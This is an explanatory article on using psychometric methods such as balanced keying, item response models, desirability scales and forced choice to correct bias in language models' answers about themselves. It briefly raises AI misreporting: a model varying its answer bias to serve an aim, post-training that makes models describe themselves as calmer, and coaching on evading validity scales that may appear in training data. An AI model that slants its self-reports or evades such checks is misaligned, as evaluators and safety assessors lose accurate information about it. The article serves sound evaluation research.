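# Correcting systematic distortion in language model self-reports with response-style methods

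## Biased answers, noisy answers and response styles

A language model's self-report is its answer to a question about its own traits, behaviour, knowledge or internal states. Psychologists have long relied on people's self-reports, and by the 1940s they had shown that these answers can lean in a consistent direction. Some people agree with almost any statement. Others describe themselves as kinder or tidier than they are, or tick the middle box whatever the question. Psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities and traits with tests and questionnaires, has methods for detecting these leanings and adjusting for them. Several groups already rely on language models' self-reports, so it matters in practice whether the same methods can recover accurate information from them.

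Researchers who audit a model's personality or values mostly use questionnaires written for people. In a typical item, the model rates how well the statement "I worry about things" applies to it. According to *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026), the resulting profiles interest developers and users who care how a model will behave, safety assessors who care about risky choices, and social scientists who use models as stand-ins for human participants. Safety evaluators can also use answers to questions about capability, such as "Are you able to access the internet?"

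Researchers who study AI welfare, or whether AI systems have interests that matter morally, typically ask models questions such as "Do you feel pain?" Some developers now routinely interview their models this way. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the testing document that accompanied the model, Anthropic reported that the model's self-rated sentiment in automated interviews was among the highest and most consistent it had seen. The concern the model expressed most often was the integrity of its own self-reports.

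### Noise and bias

Suppose a model gets 40% of a set of chemistry questions right, and a researcher asks it five times to estimate that percentage. It answers 28, 47, 39, 52 and 34. Each answer is wrong, but the errors are noise, because the answers scatter around the true score and average exactly 40. A second model, with the same true score, answers 3, 22, 14, 27 and 9. These answers scatter just as widely, but around 15, so they also have a bias of −25 points.

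Now let the researcher collect 100 answers from each model. If single answers have a standard deviation of 10 points and are independent of one another, the average of *n* answers has a standard deviation of 10/√*n*, which for 100 answers is 1 point. The noisy model's average will therefore land between about 38 and 42 in 95 cases out of 100. The biased model's average will land between about 13 and 17. Statisticians write the expected squared error of an average as

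bias² + variance/*n*

and only the second term shrinks as answers accumulate. For the noisy model the typical error (the square root of that sum) falls from 10 points to 1. For the biased model it falls from about 27 points to 25, and there it stays. Averaging even makes matters worse in one respect, since the researcher now has a narrow, confident-looking range that excludes the right answer.

Noise is easy to remove from a language model's answers. A researcher can set the temperature, which controls randomness in the model's choice of words, to zero, as Meyer and colleagues did. The model then gives essentially the same answer every time, but any bias remains.

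Adding 25 to each of the biased model's answers would remove the bias. The answers would then scatter around 40, and averaging would reduce the scatter. But the researcher can't work out the figure of 25 from the hundred answers alone, and the same correction will work next time only if the bias hasn't changed. In *Response Biases in Standardised Surveys* (2016), Bogner and Landrock define response bias as a systematic deviation of the reported values from the true ones, and trace it to the respondent, the interview situation or the questionnaire. To correct for this deviation, the researcher needs information about it from either the design of the questions or a source other than the answers.

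### Rating scales and how answers lean

Most of the questionnaires at issue use rating scales. The respondent reads a statement and picks a number, say from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the scorer averages the answers to all the statements about one trait, a stable tendency that the questionnaire is meant to measure. For neuroticism, the tendency to be anxious and easily upset, "I worry about things" is a forward-keyed item because agreement indicates a high level of the trait, and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed because agreement indicates a low level. Before averaging, the scorer flips the reverse-keyed answers, so on a five-point scale a 5 becomes a 1 and a 4 becomes a 2.

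One distortion is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements whatever their content. A respondent who strongly agrees with both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" is probably not reporting a level of anxiety. The opposite tendency, to disagree with everything, is called nay-saying.

Extreme responding is a preference for the ends of the scale. *Generalized tendency to make extreme trait judgements from faces* measured it with a questionnaire of 16 unrelated statements, such as "I am a homebody", rated from 1 to 6. The score is the share of answers that are a 1 or a 6. Because the statements are unrelated, a high share mostly reflects how the person uses scales. Midpoint responding is a preference for the middle category, such as answering 3 out of 5 to "I eat more than I should" and to most other statements. It distorts scores most when the true score is far from the middle,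 according to *Distinguishing Between Models for Extreme and Midpoint Response Styles* (2025). A scale with an even number of points has no middle category, but removing that option does not reveal what the respondent would have answered without the habit.

Acquiescence, nay-saying, extreme responding and midpoint responding are response styles, which are consistent ways of answering that do not depend on what the question asks. Social desirability bias does depend on the question, because it is a shift towards whatever answer people approve of. Questionnaires for detecting it use flattering statements that are rarely true, such as "I never cover up my mistakes", and unflattering ones that are true of nearly everyone, such as having spoken ill of a friend behind their back. Seitz, Spengler and Meiser (2025), in *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?*, treat this bias as specific to the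 situation, since what counts as a good answer varies with who is asking and why. It also varies from item to item. The most desirable answer may be the top of the scale for "I am well-organized" but somewhere in the middle for "I am talkative".

This difference matters a great deal for correction. Suppose a questionnaire has balanced keying, with equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. An acquiescent respondent shifts toward agreement on both kinds of item, which neither calmness nor anxiety would cause, so the acquiescence is detectable. A respondent who wants to seem calm disagrees with "I worry about things" and agrees with "I keep my cool", just as a calm person would, so social desirability looks like the trait in the scores, as Meyer and colleagues point out.

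### Reliability and validity

Psychologists judge a questionnaire by its reliability, which is how consistent its results are across occasions and items, and its validity, which is how well it measures what it is meant to measure. A model that puts its chemistry score at 15 every time it is asked is perfectly reliable but wrong by 25 points. Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 5 rates its own sentiment very consistently is likewise evidence of reliability, but it doesn't show whether the ratings correspond to anything.

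Researchers often estimate a scale's reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which is based on how strongly the scale's items correlate with one another. They reason that items which correlate probably reflect one underlying trait, but response styles can also make items correlate. If three respondents ignore the content of ten forward-keyed items, and one marks 5 throughout, one marks 4 and one marks 2, the items correlate perfectly and alpha reaches its maximum of 1. The respondents then appear to have three different levels of the trait.

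Now reword five of the ten items so that they are reverse-keyed, and let the same three respondents carry on as before. After flipping, the first has five 5s and five 1s, the second five 4s and five 2s, and the third five 2s and five 4s. All three average 3. The differences between them were differences in style, and balanced keying has removed them from the score. (What can be calculated from such patterns, and under what assumptions, takes some algebra.)

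Textbook psychometrics divides the variation in scores into true variation and error, and *The Relationship of Insufficient Effort Responding and Response Styles* follows the usual practice of counting response styles as error. That is reasonable as long as we remember that this error recurs across items. It can therefore raise a reliability coefficient, and adding more items of the same kind will not remove it.

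### From response sets to language models

Much of this goes back to the psychologist Lee Cronbach, after whom alpha is named. In 1942 he studied students who tend to answer "true" when unsure in true–false examinations. As Messick explains in the encyclopedia article *Response Sets*, this habit earns unsure students undeserved credit on true statements, which narrows the gap between strong and weak students, and loses them marks on false statements, which widens it. The score on the false statements is therefore the better measure of knowledge, although all the statements were supposed to measure the same thing.

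In 1946 Cronbach named the general phenomenon the response set, a habit or temporary disposition that leads someone to answer differently than they would if the same content were presented in another form. His 1950 paper suggested that testers change the form of the test to prevent response sets, rewrite the instructions, or compute a separate score for the response set and use it to correct the main one. It also recommended replacing fixed categories such as "true" and "false", where possible, with multiple choice or forced choice, in which the respondent chooses between statements instead of rating each one. In the 1950s Allen Edwards, another American psychologist, used forced choice to reduce the effect of social desirability. He paired statements that judges had found equally flattering, so that respondents could not make themselves look better by choosing one over the other.

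In 1958, Douglas Jackson and Samuel Messick proposed the term "response style" for response sets that are stable over time and reveal something about personality. Psychologists disagreed about how much of this was error. Messick reports that some saw desirable answers as an attempt to look good, while others saw them as accurate descriptions by people who really had desirable traits. The answers alone could not show which view was right. The various remedies have had mixed results with people.

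Researchers began applying these ideas to language models in the early 2020s. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered opinion-poll questions in ways known to shift people's answers. To test for acquiescence, for instance, they turned a choice between "more united" and "more divided" into a yes-or-no question that began "Wouldn't you agree". They built 2,578 question pairs covering five such biases and three kinds of typing error, and sampled 50 answers per question from each of nine models. No model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's on all five biases. Every model also changed its answers significantly in response to typing errors, which don't change people's answers.

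The models, from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families, are now old, and current ones may not show the same pattern. But a correction designed for human acquiescence still assumes that the respondent distorts answers in roughly the way humans do, and researchers need to show that this is true of a model before they apply the correction. Because opinion questions have no correct answer, Tjuatja and colleagues could show that a change of wording moved the answers, but not which wording made them more accurate.

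This difficulty is greatest for questions about feelings. In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, Perez and Long (2023) asked whether a model's statements about its internal states could ever count as evidence that it deserves moral consideration. They concluded that statements from the models of the time could not. Such models learn from text in which humans describe pain and desire, and can reproduce those descriptions. During post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, human raters may reward or discourage claims to have feelings, and developers may add explicit instructions. Any of these influences would bias the answers for reasons unrelated to the model's actual states, and repeating the question would not remove the bias.

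Perez and Long proposed retraining the respondent, whereas psychometrics mostly adjusts the test or the score. Researchers would train a model on questions about itself whose answers they can check, such as which of two topics it knows more about, or whether it produced a given piece of text. They would hold back whole categories of question to test whether the skill carries over to new ones, and only then ask about pain or desire. They would also train a control model on general facts and on matched questions that are not about itself, then compare how likely the two models were to claim such states.

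Some of Perez and Long's checks are essentially psychometric. For example, they suggest asking both "You're conscious, right?" and "You're not conscious, right?", which works like a pair of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. A model that agrees with both is acquiescing. But a model that consistently answers that it is not conscious may be right, or its developer may have trained it to answer that way, and the pair of questions cannot distinguish the two. Perez and Long were not confident that their proposal would work, and they accept that it is no use to anyone who believes that no AI system could be conscious. Its most doubtful step is generalizing from questions with known answers to questions without them. Any correction fitted in one setting and applied in another relies on a similar generalization.

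So before asking how much a correction improves a self-report, one has to ask what the corrected report is checked against. Psychologists call such an outside standard a criterion. The evidence on language models falls into five groups according to the criterion used, and the groups do not support equally strong conclusions:

- With nothing outside the answers, researchers can test only whether the corrected answers fit together, for example across forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.
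- With a profile assigned by the experimenter, the model has instructions to answer as, say, a very anxious person, and the test is whether the corrected score recovers that level of anxiety.
- With measured behaviour, researchers compare the model's description of what it does with what it does when they give it the task.
- With an answer key, they compare its claims to know something, or to be 90% sure of it, with how often it is right.
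- With internal activity, they compare its report with measurements of the computation inside the network, or alter that computation and see whether the report changes to match.

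## What can be recovered from answers alone

A researcher who has a model's answers to a questionnaire but nothing to check them against can still remove a bias if it leaves a different pattern in the answers than the trait being measured does. Acquiescence and nay-saying leave a different pattern when the questionnaire has both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, and simple algebra can then correct for them.

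### Separating a trait from a constant shift

Meyer and colleagues describe each answer as a sum:

answer = *m* + *k*(trait − *m*) + bias + noise

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5). The keying *k* is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The trait is the respondent's true level on the same scale. The bias is a fixed amount that moves all of the respondent's answers up (acquiescence) or down (nay-saying). The noise varies from item to item and averages zero.

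The keying mirrors the trait around the midpoint. Without bias or noise, a respondent whose neuroticism is 3.3 would answer 3.3 to "I worry about things" and 2.7 to "I keep my cool". The bias has no *k* in front of it, so it pushes both answers the same way. With enough items for the noise to average out, this gives

forward mean = trait + bias

reverse mean = 2*m* − trait + bias

These are two equations with two unknowns. Subtracting one from the other eliminates the bias, and adding them eliminates the trait:

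trait = *m* + ½(forward mean − reverse mean)

bias = ½(forward mean + reverse mean) − *m*

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed neuroticism items and 3.6 on the reverse-keyed ones, on a five-point scale with a midpoint of 3. Half the difference is 0.3, which puts the trait at 3.3. Half the sum is 3.9, which puts the bias at +0.9. Without this correction, the model would score 4.2 (very anxious) on the forward-keyed items alone and 2.4 (calm) on the reverse-keyed items alone, after reverse-scoring the 3.6.

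On a balanced scale, ordinary scoring already does the subtraction, since the average of 4.2 and 2.4 is 3.3. But with eight forward-keyed items and two reverse-keyed ones, the ordinary average would be 3.84. The half-difference would still be right on average because it weights the two kinds of item equally, but it would be noisier because half of it would depend on only two answers.

This assumes that the bias is equally strong on both kinds of item. *Measuring single constructs by single items* calls that improbable, partly because reverse-keyed items often contain a negation. If the bias in the example were 0.9 on forward-keyed items but only 0.3 on reverse-keyed ones, the means would be 4.2 and 3.0, and the formula would put the trait at 3.6, which is still much closer to the true value of 3.3 than the forward-keyed mean of 4.2 is.

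Good reverse-keyed items are hard to write, and Meyer and colleagues suggest an easier design that they have not tested. A researcher would keep the wording of every item but reverse the rating scale on half of them, so that 1 means "strongly agree". This should expose a preference for high numbers, but it would not expose a preference for agreeing, because agreeing with an item would still indicate the trait whichever way the scale runs.

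### How much of the variation is bias

The correlation *r* between the same two means, taken across models, also shows whether the models differ mainly in neuroticism or in bias. If they differ mainly in neuroticism, those with high forward means will have low reverse means, and *r* will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, those with high forward means will also have high reverse means, and *r* will be positive.

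To make this exact, write *T* for the variance of the trait across respondents and *B* for the variance of the bias, and assume that the two are independent. The trait enters the forward and reverse means with opposite signs and the bias enters with the same sign, so the covariance of the means is *B* − *T*. Each mean has variance *B* + *T*, leaving noise aside. Therefore

*r* = (*B* − *T*)/(*B* + *T*)

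and the share of the variation that comes from bias is

*B*/(*B* + *T*) = (1 + *r*)/2

If the standard deviation is 0.4 for the trait and 0.8 for the bias, the variances are 0.16 and 0.64. Then *r* is 0.48/0.80, or 0.6, and the bias share is 80%. The bias share would be zero if *r* were −1 and 50% if *r* were 0.

Noise adds to the variance of each mean but not to their covariance, so it pulls *r* towards zero and the share towards one half. With four items of each keying and a noise standard deviation of 1 per item, *r* in the example drops to 0.46 and the apparent share to 73%. With thirty of each, the share is 79%. If trait and bias are correlated, the covariance is still *B* − *T*, so *r* is still positive when *B* is larger and negative when *T* is larger, but the share is no longer exact.

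Meyer and colleagues used the share to compare 56 language models with a large sample of people, and found that bias dominated among the models. The share is calculated across a group of respondents and doesn't measure how biased any one model is. For that, a researcher needs the half-sum.

### Same answers, different explanations

The additive model always returns a trait and a bias, even when another process produced the answers. The table below adapts an example from *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* (Nieto, Garrido and colleagues, 2021). The items use a scale from 1 to 4, and the total is the sum after flipping the reverse-keyed answers.

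| Respondent | Forward-keyed answers | Reverse-keyed answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low trait, accurate | 1 1 1 2 2 | 3 3 4 4 4 | 14 |
| High trait, accurate | 4 4 4 3 3 | 2 2 1 1 1 | 36 |
| Low trait, gets the forward-keyed items backwards | 4 4 4 3 3 | 3 3 4 4 4 | 25 |
| High trait, gets the reverse-keyed items backwards | 4 4 4 3 3 | 3 3 4 4 4 | 25 |

The last two rows are identical. Fitting the additive model to those ten answers gives an average trait of 2.5 and an acquiescence of +1.1, which is wrong for both respondents. A language model that mishandles negation could produce the last row without any tendency to agree.

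Nieto and colleagues simulated thousands of such answer sheets, so they knew every respondent's score before contamination. In each simulated sample, 40% of respondents answered some items inconsistently because of carelessness, difficulty processing the wording, or acquiescence. They compared an ordinary one-factor model with one that added a random intercept, which is another form of the bias term above and shifts all of a respondent's answers by the same amount.

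The random intercept greatly improved the statistical fit but did not improve the scores. Under acquiescence, scores from both models correlated 0.95 on average with the uncontaminated ones, because the scales were balanced and ordinary scoring had already cancelled most of the shift. Under carelessness, the model with the random intercept did slightly worse than the one without it (0.90 against 0.93). Neither model recovered the scores of careless respondents who got all the reverse-keyed items backwards (correlations of 0.01 and 0.19). A researcher who sees the fit improve can therefore conclude that something besides the trait affects the answers, but not that the corrected scores are more accurate.

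### Extreme responding as a stretch of the scale

Extreme responding moves answers away from the midpoint in both directions, so a constant shift cannot describe it. A simple extension multiplies the trait's distance from the midpoint by a stretch factor *s*:

answer = *m* + *s* × *k*(trait − *m*) + bias + noise

An extreme responder has an *s* above 1, and someone who favours the middle has an *s* below 1. Subtracting the reverse mean from the forward mean still removes the bias, but it leaves *s* × (trait − *m*). A respondent with a trait of 3.5 and a stretch of 2 therefore gets a score of 4.0, the same as a respondent with a trait of 4.0 and a stretch of 1. Balanced keying does not help, because the stretch affects forward and reverse items alike. Measuring five traits at once is not enough by itself either, because it gives five differences for six unknowns, the five traits and *s*.

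Averaging answers discards information. The answers 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5, 5, 5, 1 both average 4, but the second set looks much more like extreme responding. Item response models use this information by assigning a probability to each answer category on each item, and psychologists have extended them with parameters for response styles.

One extension is the multidimensional nominal response model. As Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting for Extreme Response Style*, set it out for a four-point scale, each category has a weight, and its probability is its weight divided by the sum of the four weights:

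weight = exp(*a* × trait score × trait + *c* × style score × style + intercept)

The slopes *a* and *c* measure how strongly the trait and the style affect answers to the item. The four categories have trait scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, so a higher trait makes higher answers more likely. Their style scores are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so a stronger style makes both end categories more likely. Schoenmakers and colleagues used slopes of 1.5 and a symmetric item in their simulations. With those settings, an average respondent with no extreme style picks an end category 18% of the time, and one unit of style raises that to 50%.

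A tree model instead divides the answer into decisions. The respondent first agrees or disagrees, then chooses a moderate or extreme version of that answer. In Schoenmakers and colleagues' version, the trait affects every decision and the style affects only the later ones. Among agreeing answers, trait and style both make the top category more likely. Among disagreeing answers, the trait still makes the higher category more likely, but the style makes the lowest more likely. This difference between the branches lets the researcher separate trait from style, much as reverse-keyed items separate a trait from acquiescence. To estimate how trait and style correlate, the researcher must also assume that each has an equally strong effect on both branches.

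Both kinds of model need further conditions. *Accounting for response styles in rating data using IRT and IRTree models* (Meiser, Ulitzsch and Henninger, 2026) explains that the researcher has to fix the average of each trait and style, usually at zero, and in some cases its variance, because the answers do not determine a zero point or a unit. Items that range from easy to hard to agree with help, as does measuring several traits, since a style should recur across all of them. The standard models also assume that a style has the same influence on every item and every respondent. Even an elaborate model of acquiescence still needs reverse-keyed items.

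When answers cluster at one end of the scale, the style parameter can absorb variation that belongs to the trait. If nearly everyone agrees with nearly everything, for example, the extreme answers are also the high answers. Merhof, Böhm and Meiser (2023), in *Separation of Traits and Extreme Response Style in IRTree Models*, call this mimicry. They simulated respondents with no response style and fitted a tree model in which only the style governed the choice of extreme answers. The estimated style overlapped more with the trait as the answers became more lopsided. Letting the trait also affect the later decisions, as in the tree model above, reduced the overlap.

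The choice of model can also change the conclusion. Under the multidimensional model, a stronger tendency to give extreme responses can alter the chance of agreeing at all, whereas under the tree model it cannot. Schoenmakers and colleagues generated data from each model and analysed it with the other. The groups differed in extreme responding, and the items were hard to agree with. The tree model corrected too little and the multidimensional model too much, though both did better than no correction.

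Schoenmakers and colleagues then compared how hard students in Malaysia and Costa Rica said they worked at mathematics. Without correction, Malaysia scored 0.36 Costa Rican standard deviations lower. The tree model reduced the gap to 0.15 and the multidimensional model reduced it to 0.03, which was no longer statistically significant. The tree model fitted these data best, but they suggest that it may be more useful to choose between the models based on what one thinks extreme responding is, which the answers alone do not determine.

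Studies of language models are also short of respondents. Meiser and colleagues illustrate their method with 477 people, while a researcher may have only a few dozen models. Sampling one model hundreds of times does not produce hundreds of respondents with different traits. Meyer and colleagues left extreme responding out of their analysis, noting that including it would require more from the questionnaires.

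### Biases that no scoring formula can remove

*Social desirability.* Suppose the model with a neuroticism of 3.3 is not acquiescent, but its answers make it look 0.8 points calmer than it is. Its forward mean falls to 2.5 and its reverse mean rises to 3.5. The formulas return a trait of 2.5 and a bias of zero, as they would for a model that is that calm. In the equation, social desirability is in the same bracket as the trait, so we can recover only their sum from the answers. The bias share can't separate them either, because it counts differences in desirability as differences in trait.

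Separating the parts of that sum requires information about which answers are desirable. Forced choice uses this information and has its own scoring models. Seitz and colleagues extend the multidimensional nominal response model to faking. But an estimate of an answer's desirability is not enough to determine whether a particular respondent gave it because it was desirable or because it was true.

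Answers alone cannot reveal a bias that shifts every respondent's score by the same amount. Suppose three models have true neuroticism scores of 2.8, 3.3 and 3.8, and similar post-training has made each describe itself as 0.8 points calmer. They score 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0. The order and the gaps are still correct, which may be all that someone choosing between the models needs. But three calmer models with no bias would give the same scores, so the researcher cannot tell whether any of the three is anxious. Item response models do not solve this, because they set the average by convention.

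Shared acquiescence is easier to deal with, because the half-sum measures it if the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items are exact opposites. If every model instead agrees with the reverse-keyed statements 0.4 points more than it would with exact opposites, every trait estimate is 0.2 too low and every bias estimate is 0.2 too high. The bias share does not detect shared acquiescence at all. If every model acquiesces by 0.9, the variance of the bias is zero and so is the share, even though every score from forward-keyed items alone is 0.9 too high.

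Suppose a model says "0%" whenever someone asks how likely it is to succeed at a task, but its actual success rates on three tasks are 5%, 30% and 60%. A correction is a rule that turns each stated number into a better one, so it must turn every "0%" into the same number, which can be right for at most one of the three tasks. Unlike a constant shift, which preserves the differences between answers, a constant answer removes them. The same problem arises with a model whose training makes it answer "0%" to every question about whether it has feelings.

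Five of the models that Meyer and colleagues tested gave the same number to every personality item. If a model answers 5 throughout, the formulas return a bias of +2 and a trait of 3.0 on every scale. The 3.0 is just the midpoint that the researcher put into the formula, but it looks like a measurement of an average personality.

Answers alone cannot separate a trait from a bias that varies by item or setting unless the researcher adds some restriction. If each of ten items has its own bias, the researcher has ten answers and eleven unknowns (one trait and ten biases). Adding an item adds both an answer and an unknown, and asking the same items again reduces the noise but yields no new equation. The additive model avoids this problem by assuming that all ten biases are equal.

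Changes of setting cause a similar problem. Suppose a researcher estimates a bias of +0.9 during testing, but the bias in ordinary use is −0.4. For a true trait of 3.3, the mean of the forward items in ordinary use will be 2.9. Subtracting 0.9 gives 2.0, so the correction increases the error from 0.4 to 1.3. Using both forward and reversed items in the new setting would fix this for acquiescence, but not for social desirability. A respondent that chooses its answers to serve an aim may also vary the bias to suit that aim.

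### Why correction for attenuation does not help

Psychologists have another standard correction, which the British psychologist Charles Spearman introduced in the early twentieth century. It applies to correlations, such as the one between a model's self-rated caution and how cautiously it behaves. Noise in either measure weakens the correlation. *Accounting for Experimental Noise*, which is about yeast genes, has a short derivation. Independent errors average out of the covariance between two measures, but they inflate the variance of each, and a correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances. Spearman's correction undoes the inflation:

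corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

If the observed correlation is 0.30 and both reliabilities are 0.60, correcting for unreliability gives 0.50. The corrected value can be unstable when the data are noisy. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks* reports a simulation in which the true correlation was 0.80 and the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although a correlation cannot exceed 1. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* derives a standard error for the corrected value, which at least shows how uncertain it is.

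The correction does not remove bias. A shift that is the same for every respondent has no effect on a correlation, so the formula has nothing to correct. A response style that differs between respondents does affect the correlation, but the reliability coefficient includes it in the true variation.

If the variances are 0.16 for the trait and 0.64 for the bias, as before, and noise adds 0.05 to the variance of the score, a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items has a reliability of 0.80/0.85, or 0.94. If the trait's true correlation with a perfectly measured behaviour is 0.60, the observed correlation will be 0.26 and the corrected one 0.27. The correction is small because the formula adjusts only for noise, while most of the reduction comes from the bias.

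When two questionnaires share a response style, the correction can move the estimated correlation further from the true one. If both questionnaires have these same variances, each respondent has the same bias on both, and the two traits are unrelated, the scores will correlate 0.75 because of the shared bias. The correction will raise this to 0.80, although the true correlation is zero. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* points out that Spearman's formula holds only for uncorrelated errors and derives a version for correlated ones. That version includes a term for the shared error, so the researcher must already know how large the shared bias is.

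## How well the corrections have worked with people

Ordinary answers don't contain enough information to separate social desirability from a trait. Psychologists and survey researchers have looked for the missing information in extra questionnaire items, choices between equally flattering statements, ratings of fictional people, and questions that hide the individual's answer. They have tested all four methods on people, occasionally against a criterion as good as an eye test or an official vote count.

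### Social desirability scales

One approach is to measure each person's tendency to give flattering answers and then subtract it. A common measure is the Marlowe–Crowne scale of 1960, which has 33 true–false statements such as "I have never intensely disliked anyone". Crowne (1983) explains in *This Week's Citation Classic* that the flattering answers are likely to be untrue of most people.

The usual adjustment is a regression:

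adjusted score = raw score − *b* × (desirability score − average desirability score)

Here *b* is how much the trait score changes, across respondents, for each extra point of desirability. If neuroticism falls by 0.05 for each point and the average desirability score is 16, the correction adds 0.5 to the neuroticism score of someone with a desirability score of 26. According to Wikipedia's *Social-desirability bias*, the standard scoring of the MMPI, a widely used clinical questionnaire, automatically makes this kind of adjustment. Some researchers instead discard respondents with high desirability scores.

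The adjustment assumes that the scale measures only exaggeration. But some people really do dislike almost nobody, and adjusting their scores removes part of the trait being measured.

McCrae and Costa (1983), in *Social desirability scales*, tested whether adjusting self-reports for social desirability made them more accurate, using spouse ratings of 215 adults as the criterion. In most cases the adjusted self-reports agreed less well with the spouses' ratings than the unadjusted ones did, although removing distortion should have improved agreement. *Social Desirability in Spouse Ratings* (Vésteinsdóttir, Steingrimsdottir and colleagues, 2019) reports that the correlation for neuroticism in that study fell from 0.58 to 0.49.

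Self-rated neuroticism correlated −0.49 with the Marlowe–Crowne scale. If the scale had measured only exaggeration in the self-reports, it would have been unrelated to the spouses' ratings, and correcting the self-ratings for it would have raised their correlation with the spouses' ratings from 0.58 to 0.58/√(1 − 0.49²), or about 0.67. The correlation instead fell to 0.49, which implies that scores on the scale correlated about −0.3 with the spouses' ratings of neuroticism. People who gave more flattering answers also tended to seem calmer to their spouses.

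Vésteinsdóttir and colleagues reply that spouses' ratings may be flattering too. They gave the Marlowe–Crowne scale to both partners in 70 couples. Spouses with higher desirability scores rated their partners as less neurotic (a correlation of −0.27), more agreeable (0.24) and more conscientious (0.33). When both partners exaggerate, their ratings agree more, so even a perfect correction could lower the agreement. This weakens McCrae and Costa's evidence against the adjustment without showing that the adjustment works. Couples with similar temperaments would also produce some of the same correlations.

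Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss (1996), in *Role of social desirability in personality testing for personnel selection*, pooled studies of outcomes that included job performance and success at school. Social desirability scores predicted neither, and removing them from personality scores didn't change how well those scores predicted job performance. The desirability scores did correlate with emotional stability and conscientiousness, as one would expect if they partly measured real traits.

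Faking does damage validity, so there is something to correct. Speer, Delacruz and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion‐Related Validity of Personality Assessments*, analysed 80 pairs of samples. In each pair, one sample answered honestly and the other had a motive to look good, because its members were applying for jobs or had been told to fake. Validity in the motivated samples was only 64% to 72% of that in the honest samples, depending on the trait.

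People who still defend desirability scales mostly do so as a way to spot gross faking. McCrae and Costa's volunteers answered anonymously and had nothing to gain, but Vésteinsdóttir and colleagues cite other studies in which the scales did detect fakers. Scores also vary with real stakes. In *Substance and style in socially desirable responding*, army officer trainees scored higher as applicants than three years later, although they largely kept their rank order. A desirability score therefore reflects both the occasion and the person. A very high score may justify a second look at the answers, but researchers can't use it to work out how much to correct them.

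Even for detection, a lot depends on how many people fake. Suppose a scale flags 70% of fakers and 10% of honest respondents, and one respondent in ten is faking. Among 1,000 respondents it will flag 70 fakers and 90 honest people. (A related technique asks about things that don't exist, so that any claim to know them must be false.)

Coaching makes detection harder still. In 1995 the psychologists Ruth Baer, Martha Wetter and David Berry asked students to try to appear well adjusted on the MMPI-2. Students who had learned how its validity scales worked were much harder to detect than the rest. People can avoid detection by admitting a few ordinary faults while hiding the ones that matter. Descriptions of these scales are widely available, so a language model's training data probably includes some of this coaching.

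### Forced choice

Forced choice is meant to prevent people from exaggerating. An applicant who rates "I am friendly", "I am diligent" and "I am sociable" separately can strongly agree with all of them, but if she has to rank them, she must put one last. As in Edwards's pairs, the statements should be equally flattering, so that her ranking depends on her traits.

Scoring the choices is difficult. Suppose Ana's levels on the three traits are 5, 4 and 3, and Ben's are 3, 2 and 1. They will rank the statements identically, although Ana is higher on every trait. Before trying the format on language models, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) explain in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* that counting choices gives everyone the same total. Such scores, which psychologists call ipsative, show which of Ana's traits is strongest, but not whether she has more of it than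 Ben.

Item response models can get around this. In the model used by Kreitchmann, Abad and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling for Response Biases in Self-Report Scales*, the probability of choosing the first statement in a pair is

1 / (1 + exp(−(*a*₁*θ*₁ − *a*₂*θ*₂ + *c*)))

where *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the respondent's levels on the two traits, *a*₁ and *a*₂ are slopes, and *c* is a constant for the pair. If both statements are forward-keyed with equal slopes, the choice depends only on the difference between the traits, and Ana and Ben look the same. If the second statement is reverse-keyed, *a*₂ is negative and the choice depends on the sum of the traits, which is higher for Ana. The sum and the difference together determine both levels.

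A mixed pair such as "I am diligent" and "I lose my temper" has an obvious best answer. Kreitchmann and colleagues point out that such pairs are especially hard to balance for desirability, so the pairs that help most with scoring are also the easiest to fake. *Why Forced-Choice and Likert Items Provide the Same Information on Personality* (Bäckström and Björklund, 2023) reports simulations in which forced-choice scores from many items with mixed keying converged on rating-scale scores, including the social desirability in them. Bäckström and Björklund recommend rewording the items to be neutral instead, which can help in either format.

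Studies of real questionnaires are more encouraging. *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (Cao and Drasgow, 2019) compared forced-choice scores when little was at stake with scores when respondents had a real or simulated reason to look good. The average increase was only 0.06 standard deviations. Scores rose less when the statements were balanced in desirability, and more on traits relevant to the job.

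That average is probably too optimistic. A single study of a US military questionnaire supplied more than 120,000 of the respondents. Its low-stakes group took the questionnaire alongside real selection tests, and nobody told them it was only for research. Both groups may have been trying to look good, which would make the difference between them small whatever the format. Real applicants also still raise their forced-choice scores for conscientiousness, the trait employers tend to value most. Across 16 applicant samples, those scores were 0.35 standard deviations higher than in the comparison groups.

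Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues (2023) made a fairer comparison in *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field*, which pooled only studies that used matched questionnaires in the two formats. Faking raised rating-scale scores by 0.75 standard deviations and forced-choice scores by 0.41. For traits that were desirable in the setting, the increases were 0.99 and 0.61. The two formats had similar validity overall, but forced choice was more valid when people faked. Forced choice therefore removes roughly 40% of the shift, but respondents who know what the assessor wants can still change their scores considerably.

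The scoring method may matter as much as the format. Fisher, Robie and colleagues (2019), in *Criterion-related Validity of Forced-Choice Personality Measures*, scored the same kind of forced-choice data in two ways, using 11 samples totalling about 600 people. Traditional scores had an average corrected correlation of 0.38 with job performance, compared with 0.00 for scores from an item response model designed to solve the ipsative problem. This may not generalize, since other comparisons have slightly favoured item response scoring, but a model that looks better in theory still needs to be checked against a criterion.

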